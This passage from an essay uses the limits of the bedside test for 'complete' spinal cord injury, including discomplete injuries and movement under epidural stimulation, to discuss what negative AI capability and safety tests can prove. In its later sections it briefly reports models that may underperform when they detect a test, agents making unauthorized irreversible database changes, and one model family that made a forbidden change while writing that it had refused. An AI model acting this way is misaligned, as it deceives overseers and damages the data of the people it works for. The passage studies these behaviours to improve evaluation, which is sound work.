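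The study was very small, with only five women. Even if the four with complete injuries had been a random sample, four positive results out of four would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as low as 40 percent. The small sample is a serious problem for estimating how common the response is, but it matters less for the claim that sensation can survive a complete injury, which a single sound case would establish.

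It is harder to establish that the vagus carries the signal, because nobody blocked the nerve in these women to see whether the response disappeared. The same brainstem region also receives signals from pressure sensors in the arteries, and in the earlier study blood pressure rose during orgasm. A reflex in the lower cord could in principle have raised the women's blood pressure and activated the region indirectly, although that wouldn't explain why they felt the stimulation itself.

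Some fibers in the cord may also have survived. Whipple raises this possibility, pointing out that doctors don't establish a complete injury by inspecting the cord. The 2004 study located the injuries with MRI, but a scan cannot show that every fiber is gone. If a woman's injury was at T10, hypogastric fibers entering there might have reached the brain by the ordinary route, because the association's convention defines the level of an injury as the lowest segment that still works normally. The women with injuries at T7 and T8 in the earlier study are better evidence on this point.

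Another of Whipple's alternatives is mental imagery. In a separate experiment, women without injuries had orgasms from imagery alone, and their pain thresholds and blood pressure rose about as much as with physical stimulation. The injured women said they had not used imagery, but the researchers had to rely on their reports.

The best evidence for the vagus comes from rats. Researchers injected a tracer into the wall of the cervix and uterus and later found it in the cell bodies of the vagus nerve. In another experiment, they cut either the spinal cord or all three of the known genital nerves, and the animals' responses to stimulation weakened but did not disappear. When they then cut the vagus as well, the remaining responses stopped. The human studies lack this direct test. Not all the rat results agree, though. In earlier experiments, cutting only the pelvic and hypogastric nerves was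 enough to block the pain relief that stimulation produced.

Later work has not settled the question. *Neurophysiology of male sexual arousal*, a 2024 review, repeats that women can still have orgasms after such an injury, with brain activity visible on functional MRI, but it describes the cord as transected, which a grade of A doesn't establish. *A Human Sensory Pathway Connecting the Foot to Ipsilateral Face* proposes a different route that partly avoids the cord and cites imaging evidence that touch signals can bypass a complete injury by an unknown path. If so, other routes may exist, which makes it harder to attribute the orgasms to the vagus in particular. SCIRE Project's *Sexual Response in Women With SCI*, an evidence review, still describes the vagus route as a hypothesis.

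SCIRE Project also reports that women whose injury has destroyed the local nerves at S2 to S5 are less likely to have orgasms than women with other cord injuries. If the vagus were enough by itself, losing those nerves should make little difference. One possible explanation is that the vagus carries some sensation to the brain, but orgasm usually also needs a working reflex in the sacral cord.

In New Mobility's *Pleasure Principles*, the researcher Sipski-Alexander suggests that part of this sensory function may depend only on the autonomic nervous system, without processing by the brain. That fits the importance of the sacral reflex, but it doesn't easily explain the change in the fingers' sensitivity to pain, which would be unlikely if nothing reached the brain.

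The evidence that signals reach the brain is better than the evidence about how they get there. Whatever the route, women with no feeling at S4–S5 could feel stimulation from another part of the pelvis. The sacral tests have limited coverage, meaning that they examine only some of the possible routes to a function. Testers would not have known to look for the untested route if patients hadn't reported a sensation that was impossible according to the accepted anatomy.

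### Autonomic functions

The autonomic nervous system controls blood pressure, the bladder, the bowel and the physical signs of sexual arousal. None of this counts toward the grade, yet *Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury* describes grade A as the loss of all cord function below the injury, including autonomic function and reflexes.

That description may fit the first days, when spinal shock suppresses reflexes, but many come back. AAPM&R's *Sexuality and reproduction after SCI* reports that 93 percent of people with complete injuries regain reflex erections if the injury is high enough to leave the sacral cord and its roots intact. *Consequences of spinal cord injury on the sympathetic nervous system* notes that reflex lubrication still works in women with injuries at or above T12. These responses run through the sacral cord without involving the brain, so losing the connection to the brain doesn't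 abolish them. In mice and rats, cutting the cord makes touch-induced erections easier to produce, because the brain normally inhibits the reflex.

Two people with a grade of A can therefore have almost opposite abilities. Someone with an injury in the upper chest may have paralyzed legs but working sacral reflexes. The walking patient at T12 has probably lost those reflexes if, as the committee suggests, the sacral roots are damaged.

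A separate form, the International Standards to Document Remaining Autonomic Function after Spinal Cord Injury, covers these functions. It is not formally part of the main exam, but the 2019 standards recommend completing it alongside that exam, and Snider and colleagues strengthened this to "strongly recommended" in 2025. Their recommendation applies even to people with a grade of E, whose results on the main exam are all normal. Someone with that grade whose original injury was at T1 may have more autonomic trouble than someone injured at T11, but the worksheet would show the difference only if the examiner had written the original level in the comments box.

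## Signals the exam cannot detect, and movement that appears under stimulation

The walking patient's leg movement was easy to see but didn't count toward the grade. Other people with a grade of A have signals crossing the injury that are too faint for an examiner to see or for the patient to feel. Dimitrijevic and Kakulas (2020), in *Spinal cord injuries, human neuropathology and neurophysiology*, call such an injury discomplete, meaning that the patient has no feeling or voluntary movement below it but instruments show that some signals still get through.

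A discomplete injury shows that the exam has limited sensitivity, the probability that a test detects a function that is present. Sensitivity depends on the instrument, since a wisp of cotton is a weak stimulus, and on the test conditions. The clearest evidence about conditions comes from people whose leg muscles showed no activity, even in electrode recordings, until surgeons implanted a stimulator over the lower spinal cord.

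### How instruments look for a faint signal

Surface electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to record electrical activity in muscles, including activity too weak to produce movement. The researcher asks the patient to relax, then to try to move a paralyzed ankle or hip. The patient may also hook the fingers of both hands together and pull hard, which makes the whole nervous system more excitable. If muscle activity in the legs changes in time with these efforts, the brain is probably influencing the cord below the injury. In another version of the test, the researcher stimulates the sole to provoke the reflex that pulls the foot away, and the patient tries to suppress it.

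Evoked potentials test a pathway from end to end. To test feeling, the researcher stimulates a nerve at the ankle and records from the scalp, averaging hundreds of repetitions because the response is tiny. A variant uses short laser pulses that normally sting. To test movement, the researcher holds a magnetic coil over the part of the brain that controls the legs and records from the leg muscles.

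Researchers can also use functional MRI to look for a response in the brain, for example while someone brushes a toe that the patient cannot feel. *Prevalence of discomplete sensorimotor spinal cord injury as evidenced by neurophysiological methods* (Wahlgren, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier imaging studies found surviving sensory connections in 25 to 54 percent of people with complete injuries, while studies using nerve stimulation and scalp recordings found them in 13 to 25 percent.

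### Why one group found 84 percent and another 17

Dimitrijevic's group used surface EMG on 88 people with clinically complete injuries and found some influence from the brain in 74 of them (84 percent). Dimitrijevic and Kakulas conclude that most clinically complete injuries are discomplete and that many clinicians don't realize it.

Wahlgren and colleagues examined 23 people in one Swedish region who had been injured more than two years earlier. They first repeated the bedside exam to confirm the grade, and excluded a 24th volunteer who turned out to have feeling at S4–S5. They then ran further tests and found strong evidence of a discomplete injury in 4 people (17 percent). The total rose to 9 (39 percent) when they included people with possible evidence, and to 12 (52 percent) when they also included people who only reported feeling something during the tests.

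Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 23 people, a result of 17 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval that extends up to about 39 percent. Even for the most generous count, 52 percent, the interval extends only to about 73 percent.

The two groups used different criteria. Dimitrijevic's group accepted any sign that the brain could alter muscle activity or a reflex below the injury, and gave patients several ways to produce one. Wahlgren and colleagues mostly looked for a recognizable response to a stimulus. They used EMG, but with needles in the muscle, and much of what they assessed was resting muscle activity. Their protocol lists no hand-pulling or similar maneuvers. They also excluded anyone with feeling or movement more than five levels below the injury, which may have removed some of the people most likely to have surviving connections.

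The higher figure could include false positives, because a spasm set off by the effort of pulling or of holding one's breath can look like a movement commanded by the brain. Researchers have to tell the two apart. The results of the individual tests suggest that the lower figure includes many misses.

| Test by Wahlgren and colleagues | People with a clear sign below the injury | People with a possible sign |
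|---|---|---|
| Nerve stimulation in the leg, recorded at the scalp | 0 of 23 | 0 |
| Magnetic pulse to the brain, recorded in the foot | 0 of 23 | 0 |
| Laser pulses on the foot, recorded at the scalp | 1 | 0 |
| Sweating response in the feet to a clap, shock or touch | 1 | 4 |
| Needle EMG in the leg muscles | 3 | 1 |
| Any sensation the person reported during testing | 10 | not applicable |

Only one person had clear signs on two of the instrument tests, needle EMG and sweating. The person who responded to the laser had no response on the other test of feeling, although both tests stimulated the leg and recorded from the scalp. A researcher who had used only nerve stimulation and magnetic pulses, two standard methods, would have reported that none of the 23 people had a discomplete injury.

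Some of the positive signs are weak. The needle EMG sign consisted of a muscle that had not wasted, little or no abnormal activity at rest, and some sensation during testing, so it depended partly on the person's own report. Signals for the sweating response might also travel outside the cord, through the chain of sympathetic nerves beside the spine, much as the vagus nerve may carry sensation from the pelvis.

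The ten people who reported sensations had all scored zero for feeling in the same areas of skin during the bedside exam. Electric shocks and laser pulses are much stronger than the stroke of cotton used in that exam. Wahlgren and colleagues also cite an experiment that combined heat with a treatment to make the skin more sensitive. Eight of 12 people with nerve pain noticed a change in sensation below their injury, compared with none of the 12 without it.

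### When the instruments fail too

A scalp recording with no response is evidence about the spinal cord only if the rest of the pathway works. Wahlgren and colleagues tested 135 leg nerves and found that 41 percent gave no response and another 41 percent gave an abnormal one. These results undermine many of their negative findings, because if a leg nerve cannot carry a signal to the cord, the scalp recording will show no response whatever the state of the injury higher up.

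The magnetic test had a similar problem. The researchers also applied pulses over the spine in 19 people, to see whether the leg muscles would respond to a stimulus that didn't have to come from the brain. In 10 of them the legs still didn't respond, so their lack of response to brain stimulation may not be due to the injured part of the cord.

The laser test even missed sensations that people could feel. Seventeen participants had injuries low enough on the spinal cord that the researchers expected them to feel the laser on their hands. The scalp recording showed a response in 12 of them but not in the other five, who also felt the prickling. The test's sensitivity was therefore about 71 percent on the hands, where feeling was known to be present, and it may well be lower for a weak signal from the foot.

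A single patient can look disconnected on one test and connected on another. In *Supraspinal and Afferent Signaling Facilitate Spinal Sensorimotor Network Excitability*, Militskova, Mukhametova and colleagues (2020) studied a 21-year-old woman with a grade A injury at T11. When they stimulated a nerve in her leg, they could detect the signal up to the injury but not above it. Yet when she pulled her hands against each other while upright, the response of one shin muscle to electrical stimulation rose by about half. The same maneuver also repeatedly made her big toes extend, but only when she was suspended vertically. The toe movement is harder to dismiss than the shin result, because the researchers compared eight muscles in two positions and only the shin muscle changed significantly.

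Santamaria, Benavides and colleagues (2021), in *Neurophysiological Changes in the First Year After Cell Transplantation*, followed six men with grade A injuries in an early trial of cell transplants. The trial excluded anyone whose evoked potentials showed a surviving connection before surgery. During the study, all six men nevertheless showed either small voluntary activity in leg or foot muscles or leg responses to brain stimulation. Recording during voluntary effort was the most sensitive method. Everyone received the cells and knew it, so the study can't show whether the transplants had any effect.

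They also found working connections to chest or abdominal muscles below the injury level the exam had assigned each man. Examiners presume that movement in the trunk stops where feeling does, but that presumption was wrong for these six men.

### What pathologists and scans find

Examining the cord after death avoids the problem of weak signals. In a series of 220 post-mortem examinations of people with spinal cord injuries, Kakulas found 53 people who still had nerve fibers running through the injury, even though they had no feeling or voluntary movement below it while alive. They made up 24 percent of the series, but the series also included people with incomplete injuries, so the share among complete injuries must be higher. Wahlgren and colleagues cite post-mortem studies that found some continuity across the injury in 30 to 78 percent of clinically complete cases.

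Kakulas measured the surviving white matter in three of the 53 cases and found only 1.09, 1.12 and 3.89 square millimeters. Dimitrijevic and Kakulas believe that the fibers in such tissue carry the signals that EMG detects. That is plausible, but examining a fiber under a microscope can't tell us whether it conducted signals when the person was alive.

Scans of living patients also show that an injury rarely cuts the cord in two. *Clinically complete spinal cord injury is not always anatomically complete* (Serratrice, 2026), a review of MRI studies, describes a series of 55 patients, 28 of whom were graded A. Only two had a fully severed cord. Another series, of 57 patients, found a severed cord in 7 percent. Swelling, bruising and bleeding were much more common. Bleeding inside the cord was a particularly bad sign, and in the first series all 15 patients who had it were graded A.

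A cord that looks continuous on a scan may still carry no signals. Serratrice points out that torn fibers, poor blood supply and inflammation can destroy function without leaving a visible gap. The scans are good evidence that a complete injury doesn't always mean a severed cord, but weak evidence that a particular patient has a working connection.

### Movement with the current on

In epidural stimulation, surgeons place a strip of electrodes just outside the membrane around the spinal cord. For leg movement, they put it below the injury, over the part of the cord that controls the legs. Gadot and Lu (2026), in *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury*, explain that the current mainly excites large sensory fibers where they enter the cord. This brings nerve cells in the lower cord closer to firing, so a command from the brain that was too weak to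 move a muscle may now move it.

Angeli, Edgerton and colleagues tested this in four men who had been paralyzed for at least two years (*Altering spinal cord excitability enables voluntary movements after chronic complete paralysis*, 2014). Two had a grade of A and two had a B, meaning some feeling but no voluntary movement. Before the implant, each man had at least 80 sessions of assisted treadmill training, which brought back no voluntary movement. The researchers admitted only people who showed no brain influence on their leg muscles, even during the maneuvers that had revealed discomplete injuries in others. Magnetic brain stimulation also produced no response in the legs of the three men tested.

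When the men tried to move with the stimulator off, their leg muscles showed no activity. With it on, all four could bend an ankle on command and flex the whole leg. Three could adjust the force when the researchers asked for a low, medium or full effort. The researchers had expected that the two men graded A would never move their legs, even after training.

A signal must have been getting from the brain to the legs. The current ran continuously, but the bursts of muscle activity came when the men tried to move, so the current alone wasn't causing them. The men could also time their movements to a wave on a screen, and three of them pushed harder when they heard a louder tone.

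The first man had practiced standing with the stimulator on for seven months before he tried, on his own initiative, to move his legs and found that he could. The protocol did not include asking him to try, so nobody knows whether he could have done it at the start. The other three men were tested early and moved their legs after 4, 7 and 11 days of stimulation, before any training with it.

Later studies found the same pattern in more people. Rejc, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Spinal Cord Imaging Markers and Recovery of Volitional Leg Movement*, tested 13 people, seven graded A and six graded B, before any training with the implant. None could activate their leg muscles without stimulation, but with it all 13 produced some voluntary response and managed an average of 2.7 out of four movements. At a different hospital, Gorgey, Trainer and colleagues (2023), in *A case study of percutaneous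 epidural stimulation to enable motor control*, reported voluntary movement under stimulation in two more men.

MRI did not predict who in the group of 13 would move. The scans showed anywhere from 0 to 42 percent of the cord's cross-section surviving at the injury, and this percentage was not significantly related to the number of movements a person could make. One person with an estimated 0 percent could make one of the four movements. The scan had probably missed a little tissue, as Rejc and colleagues acknowledge. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result fits poorly with Gadot and Lu's hypothesis that the benefit for movement increases with the amount of surviving white matter.

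By 2026, stimulation had enabled much more than bending an ankle. Gadot and Lu describe three people with complete paralysis who could stand, walk, cycle and swim with stimulation timed to each phase of a movement, within a day of starting it. They also report that stimulated movement often disappears within seconds of switching the device off.

### Revealing a path or creating an ability

When a patient moves for the first time in years with a spinal stimulator implanted, the stimulation may have activated a connection that was there all along, or the treatment may have built something new. The original exam could have missed a connection only in the first case. The same question arises when an AI system first shows a capability after further training.

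The three men who moved within 11 days are the best evidence that stimulation reveals surviving connections rather than creating new ones. Fibers in the central nervous system do not normally regrow across an injury, let alone in a few days, and the men lost the ability to move when the current stopped. Angeli and colleagues suggest that some fibers had survived but conducted poorly because the injury had damaged their insulation. The lower cord had also lost much of its usual input from the brain, which may have left it too unresponsive for a weak signal to produce movement.

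Under this second explanation, several negative tests can be wrong for the same reason. The bedside exam, surface EMG and magnetic stimulation all rely on activity in the same leg muscles. If the nerve cells that drive those muscles are too far from firing, all three tests will be negative, even if a command is reaching the cord below the injury. Repeating the tests under the same conditions would not reveal that command.

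Training added abilities that stimulation alone had not brought out. Two of the four men came to need less current and produced more force. One of these two, graded B, could eventually flex his leg with the stimulator off. *Motor recovery after activity-based training with spinal cord epidural stimulation* (Rejc, Angeli and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who regained voluntary leg movement and standing without stimulation over 3.7 years of training. Changes that take this long and outlast the current suggest that the nervous system adapted, though probably by making better use of surviving fibers.

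Voluntary movement may return without formal training. Peña Pino, Hoover and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Spinal Cord Stimulation After Chronic Complete Spinal Cord Injury*, followed seven people, six graded A and one graded B. The study prescribed no walking training, although some participants exercised or had therapy on their own. Four of the seven, all graded A, later moved voluntarily with the stimulator off. This was first noticed after they had accumulated between 67 and 245 days of stimulation. These four had started with stiffer, more spastic legs than the other three, which might help predict who will respond, but the comparison involves only seven people.

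An implant isn't always necessary either. In *Training with brain-machine interfaces, visuo-tactile feedback and assisted locomotion*, seven people injured years earlier trained for 28 months with equipment that responded to their brain activity. Six started with a grade of A and one with a grade of B. All seven improved by at least one grade. Only 5.6 percent of people with a grade of A improve to a better grade between the first and fifth years after injury, so six out of six is far more than doctors would expect. But all the participants trained with the equipment, so the study can't separate its effect from that of intensive practice and attention.

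Other movement needs no connection to the brain. Rejc, Angeli and Harkema (2015) report in *Effects of Lumbosacral Spinal Cord Epidural Stimulation for Standing* that the four men in the 2014 study learned to stand under stimulation after 80 training sessions. The two with a grade of A needed only their hands on a bar for balance. With the same current, their leg muscles did little while they sat but became active when they put weight on their legs, which suggests that the cord was responding to signals from the legs. The settings that worked best for standing did not let the men move their legs at will. Standing under stimulation is therefore poor evidence that signals cross the injury.

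The stimulation settings had to suit the person. With one man's best settings, another person could not stand without help at the knees and hips, and the electrode strip allowed about 43 million combinations. A researcher who tried a few settings and saw no movement would have had little reason to conclude that the person couldn't move.

### How much the stimulation studies establish

These studies show that some people still had a working path from the brain to the legs after every available test had classed them as disconnected. A few sound cases are enough to show that such paths exist, but the studies cannot show how common they are among everyone with a grade of A, because the participants were a selected group. They were healthy enough for surgery, and both the 2014 study and the one by Peña Pino and colleagues required working reflexes below the injury. The reflex requirement would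 exclude people whose injury had destroyed the nerve roots to their legs.

The groups are also very small. Gadot and Lu cite a 2024 review that pooled 306 patients from 64 studies, an average of fewer than five per study. They list limited blinding, surgical risk and wide differences between patients among the obstacles to making stimulation a standard treatment. Limited blinding matters more for claims about long-term benefit than for the basic finding, since hope alone is unlikely to make an otherwise inactive muscle contract only when the current is on.

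Sometimes a change of position is enough to bring out movement. *Sensory Information Modulates Voluntary Movement in an Individual* describes a 31-year-old man with a grade A injury at C3 who scored zero for strength in every key muscle. After a year of intensive training, he could do a push-up if someone set his hands flat on a mat, supported his elbows and put a soft half-ball under his hips. Lying on his back, he could push a leg press against 20 pounds with his left leg and 24.5 pounds with his right, but he couldn't straighten his knee when seated. His leg muscles were very stiff, and the researchers think he had learned to use this stiffness to help him move. His grade stayed at A, and little of what he could do carried over into independent living.

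### Should a faint signal change the grade?

A clinician could reply that a signal the patient can't feel or use need not change the grade. The evidence partly supports this. In the study by Wahlgren and colleagues, people with discomplete injuries did not differ from the others in pain or spasticity, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference. The six men in the transplant trial showed no improvement on the bedside exam. Different instruments also give such different results for the same people that a grade based on them would depend on which test the laboratory chose.

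Serratrice describes the grading scale as a tool for measuring function and says it never directly reflected the state of the cord. That is hard to reconcile with the standards committee's defense of the walking patient's grade. If the grade measures nerve damage, surviving fibers should matter, and if it measures function, walking should too. It is more defensible to claim only that the grade records the result of a standard bedside exam, which doctors can repeat cheaply and which helps predict recovery.

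Wahlgren and colleagues expect detecting discomplete injuries to become more important as treatments such as stimulation improve. It may, but most people in the stimulation studies moved under stimulation even though none had a detectable signal beforehand. A doctor who offered the implant only to patients with a positive recording would have turned all of them away. Keeping the grade at A is reasonable in such cases, as long as nobody tells the patient that the grade proves the cord is severed.

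## When silence at a test point is evidence of absence

An injury is complete by definition if a properly done exam finds no function at S4–S5. The definition depends only on those segments, so the label is correct even for a patient who walks. The broader claim that nothing works in any segment below the injury would be false for that patient.

The same distinction applies in AI testing. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that evaluators often present inferences as simple measurements. The results are inferences because treating a score as evidence of a capability already assumes a theory. The conclusion that an agent can't do something is therefore only as sound as its premises.

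### Four premises

A doctor who finds no response at S4–S5 needs four premises to conclude that nothing works below the injury and nothing will. The medical evidence casts doubt on each of them.

1. Any surviving function would reach the test point. The walking patient's leg movement did not.
2. The test would detect it there. In discomplete injuries, some signals cross the damage but are too faint for a bedside exam.
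3. The patient was able to respond and was trying to. Some early exams probably missed function in patients who were hard to examine.
4. What is absent now will stay absent. Many people with a grade of A in the first month have an incomplete injury a year later.

A doctor who makes a claim only about the patient's condition today doesn't need the last premise. The third premise is usually safe to assume for patients, but not for AI systems.

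If each of the four premises is 90 percent likely to be true, independently of the others, there is a 66 percent chance that all four are true. The argument would therefore be unsound about a third of the time. Its conclusion can still be true in those cases, since a patient can have no function left for reasons the exam didn't test.

### How much one negative test is worth

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patient has some remaining function. The test never gives a false positive, and its sensitivity is 0.9. Out of 200 such patients, 100 have remaining function, and the test finds it in 90 and misses it in 10. The other 100 all test negative, so 10 of the 110 negative results (9 percent) come from patients who do have function. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the test misses 50 patients, and the figure rises to 50 out of 150, or 33 percent.

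This is Bayes' rule. If p is the chance of surviving function before the test and s is the sensitivity, the chance after a negative result is p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p). The starting estimate matters as much as the test. A negative result from the better test lowers a starting estimate of 90 percent only to 47 percent, while even the worse test lowers an estimate of 10 percent to 5 percent. Two people can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same result without either making a mistake. If an AI system fails a task that similar systems do easily, a sensible first guess is that the test was faulty.

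Researchers usually measure sensitivity by testing subjects known to have the function. At the laser test's sensitivity of about 71 percent on the hands, a negative result lowers a 50 percent estimate that the function is present to about 23 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks for the same measurement in AI testing, using a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure elicits the capability. Even a reported figure could be too high, because the model under test might detect the test and underperform when the reference model did not.

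A single run of an AI agent can have very low sensitivity. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models write access to a simulated company's database and ran each of 20 tasks at least eight times. After every run, software checked the database for unauthorized, irreversible changes. In the first group of models, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, and a single run of one of these caused no damage 80 percent of the time. The figure was 57.5 percent in a second group, but with only five combinations. No combination caused damage on every run.

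Khurdi measured harm rather than capability, but the same arithmetic applies to capability tests. If a test has a sensitivity of 0.2, a negative result lowers a 50 percent estimate that the capability is present only to 44 percent. The most capable model in the study caused damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84 percent of the time, and 16 runs would all miss it about 7 percent of the time.

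More runs would not have helped an examiner who looked in the wrong place. One family of models made a forbidden change while writing that it had refused to make it. A grader that read only the transcript would have scored all of those runs as safe.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Failing to find evidence of a capability can be evidence that it is absent, so the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if taken literally. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives the general argument. The probability of a hypothesis before a test is a weighted average of its probability after a positive result and its probability after a negative one, so if a positive result would raise it, a negative result must lower it.

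The essay adds that the drop can be very small. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is only weak evidence that a species never existed. If a test has a sensitivity of 0.01 and no false positives, a negative result moves a 50 percent estimate to 49.7 percent, while a positive result moves it to 100 percent. The slogan is a fair warning about tests like that one, but bad advice about a test that would almost certainly have found something.

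Philosophers who have analyzed the slogan using probability add that a failed search is evidence of absence only if it had some chance of succeeding. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who trawls the sea with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The catch would look the same whether or not small fish existed, so it is no evidence about them. A sacral exam has the same problem when the patient's lowest nerve roots are gone, because it would find no response whether or not signals could still pass the injury in the spinal cord.

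Other philosophers ask whether we would have heard about a capability by now if it existed. If a public chatbot could play chess like a grandmaster, users would have posted the games within days, so the lack of such games is good evidence that it can't. But a criminal who got useful help with a break-in has good reason to keep quiet, so silence from the same number of users is much weaker evidence that the chatbot can't give such help.

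The details of a negative result are also usually informative. Two patients who feel nothing at S4–S5 can have different chances of recovery, depending on how far feeling extends below the injury. Similarly, an agent fails a task whether it completes nine of the ten steps or stops at the first, so a tester who records only "failed" loses most of the evidence about which agents are close to succeeding.

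### Tests that miss the same things

When one negative test is weak evidence of absence, running more tests helps if each has an independent chance of finding the function, but not if they all have the same gap in their coverage.

Suppose that 20 percent of people with surviving function have it only along routes the test doesn't examine. In the other 80 percent, the test has a sensitivity of 0.9, as before, and repeats are independent.

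| Negative tests in a row | Chance that function remains if the test examines every route | Chance if 20 percent of cases use unexamined routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 16.7% |

The right-hand column stops at about 17 percent because 20 out of 100 people with function use a route the exam doesn't check, so they always test negative. They end up grouped with the 100 people who have no function, and 20 out of 120 is about 17 percent.

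After two negative tests, a third negative test of the same kind lowers the estimate by only half a percentage point. A negative result from a new test that examines the neglected routes, but detects only half of what is there, would lower it from 17.2 to 9.7 percent. Repeating the original kind of test may never lower the estimate that far, however good the test is.

Negative results cannot show how large the gap is. Doctors learned about it from other sources, such as patients' reports and registry data. Different instruments can also share a gap, as the bedside exam, surface EMG and magnetic stimulation did in men who later moved under spinal stimulation.

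*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes the same problem for AI systems whose behavior depends on a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car. A customer in the mountains would drive in snow on nearly every trip, but snow might turn up in only one test drive out of 10,000. At that rate, 299 drives have a 97 percent chance of including no snow, and a tester would need about 30,000 drives to be 95 percent sure of seeing it once.

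Srivastava also proves that choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't solve the problem in the worst case, where those results give no clue to where the rare condition lies. Real testers often do better, since a tester who thinks of snow, for example, can drive to where it is. The result matters mainly for conditions that nobody has thought of.

Testers can estimate, within limits, how much remains unseen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the chance that a system will fail in a way testers haven't yet observed. It checks the method on 1,000 simulated evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a fixed collection of 4,961, so that the true chance is known at every step. But the bound applies only to further sessions from the same collection. If the collection contains no snow, the bound leaves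 out failures that snow would cause.

### What a run of failures rules out

Leaving aside the blind spots, assume that every trial is a fair, independent attempt with the same chance of success, p. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run of failures that long would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

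Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, many of whom were then reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The paper advised using the rule only above about 30 cases. With 10 cases, it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

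| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | practically certain |
| 100 | 3.0% | practically certain |
| 299 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

It takes 299 straight failures to get the bound below 1 percent, but the risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker will make. A success rate of one in a thousand gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, so almost 3,000 straight failures in testing could still leave an attacker who tries 1,000 times with better than even odds. To hold the attacker's chance to 5 percent, a tester needs about 58 failed trials for every attempt the attacker can make. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) works on this more useful kind of bound, which limits the probability that an agent completes a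 multi-step task within a given number of attempts.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests asking of any report of zero side effects how thorough the researchers' detection methods were, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The formula uses only the number of patients and assumes that the researchers would have noticed any event that occurred.

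It also assumes that later attempts will resemble those in the test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) states formally that performance on one distribution of tasks gives no guarantee about performance on another. If the four men in the 2014 stimulation study had tried and failed to move their legs thousands of times with the stimulator off, the bound would have been very close to zero, but it would not have applied once the stimulator was on.

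This also explains why a statistical bound is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capabilities. The formula limits how often a system succeeds under the conditions of the test. Their claim concerns the best the system could do under any conditions, which a run of failures does not bound.

### What counts as one trial

The number n has to count independent attempts, and it is easy to inflate. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run only one trial. Prompts written from a shared template also tend to succeed or fail together. If each template produces 25 prompts, with a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, a benchmark of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 153 independent ones.

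Developers don't count the same things either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at developers' published zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted separate tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task's difficulty. A zero means something different in each case, and none of these counts can go straight into the formula. A "0%" published without a count may be a small number rounded down.

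Counting trials correctly can also make a negative result look stronger. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would succeed 90 percent of the time against a model with the dangerous property and 10 percent of the time against one without it. One failure of that campaign cuts the odds that the model has the property by a factor of nine. If each prompt on a fixed list had a one in 1,000 chance of success against the dangerous model and a one in 2,000 chance against the other, it would take about 4,400 failures to cut the odds as much. These figures are invented, but they show why a testing budget is often better spent on skilled elicitation than on a longer list of prompts.

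Kaur defends negative results within limits. If a model produces harmful output either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time, 520 prompts with no harmful output favor the lower rate by about 14 to 1, which is substantial evidence. But Kaur agrees that no number of failed attempts can settle whether the model can ever produce such output, while a single reproduced success can.

### Testing for absence directly

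Most statistical tests in research assume there is no effect, then check whether the data contradict that assumption. This puts the burden of proof in the wrong place when testing for a dangerous capability, because a small, careless study will usually find nothing. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) reverses this assumption. The tester first sets a threshold, the success rate that would be dangerous, and assumes the model's true rate is at or above it. The tester may claim absence only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

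With a threshold of 1 percent and the usual 5 percent risk of error, 299 trials without a success are enough for a verdict of absence. But a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent, well under the threshold, will still succeed at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time, and the test will then fail to clear it. The test's power is the chance of correctly reaching a verdict of absence. Raising it to 95 percent for this model would take about 630 trials and a rule that allows up to two successes.

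Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt a method from the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each trial, the tester updates the odds between two possible success rates, for example 0.1 percent and 1 percent. Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides them by ten. Starting from even odds, it takes about 325 straight failures to reach 19 to 1, and a single success along the way adds about 250 to that number. They report that the sequential test needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In this example, the average would be about 390 trials instead of 630.

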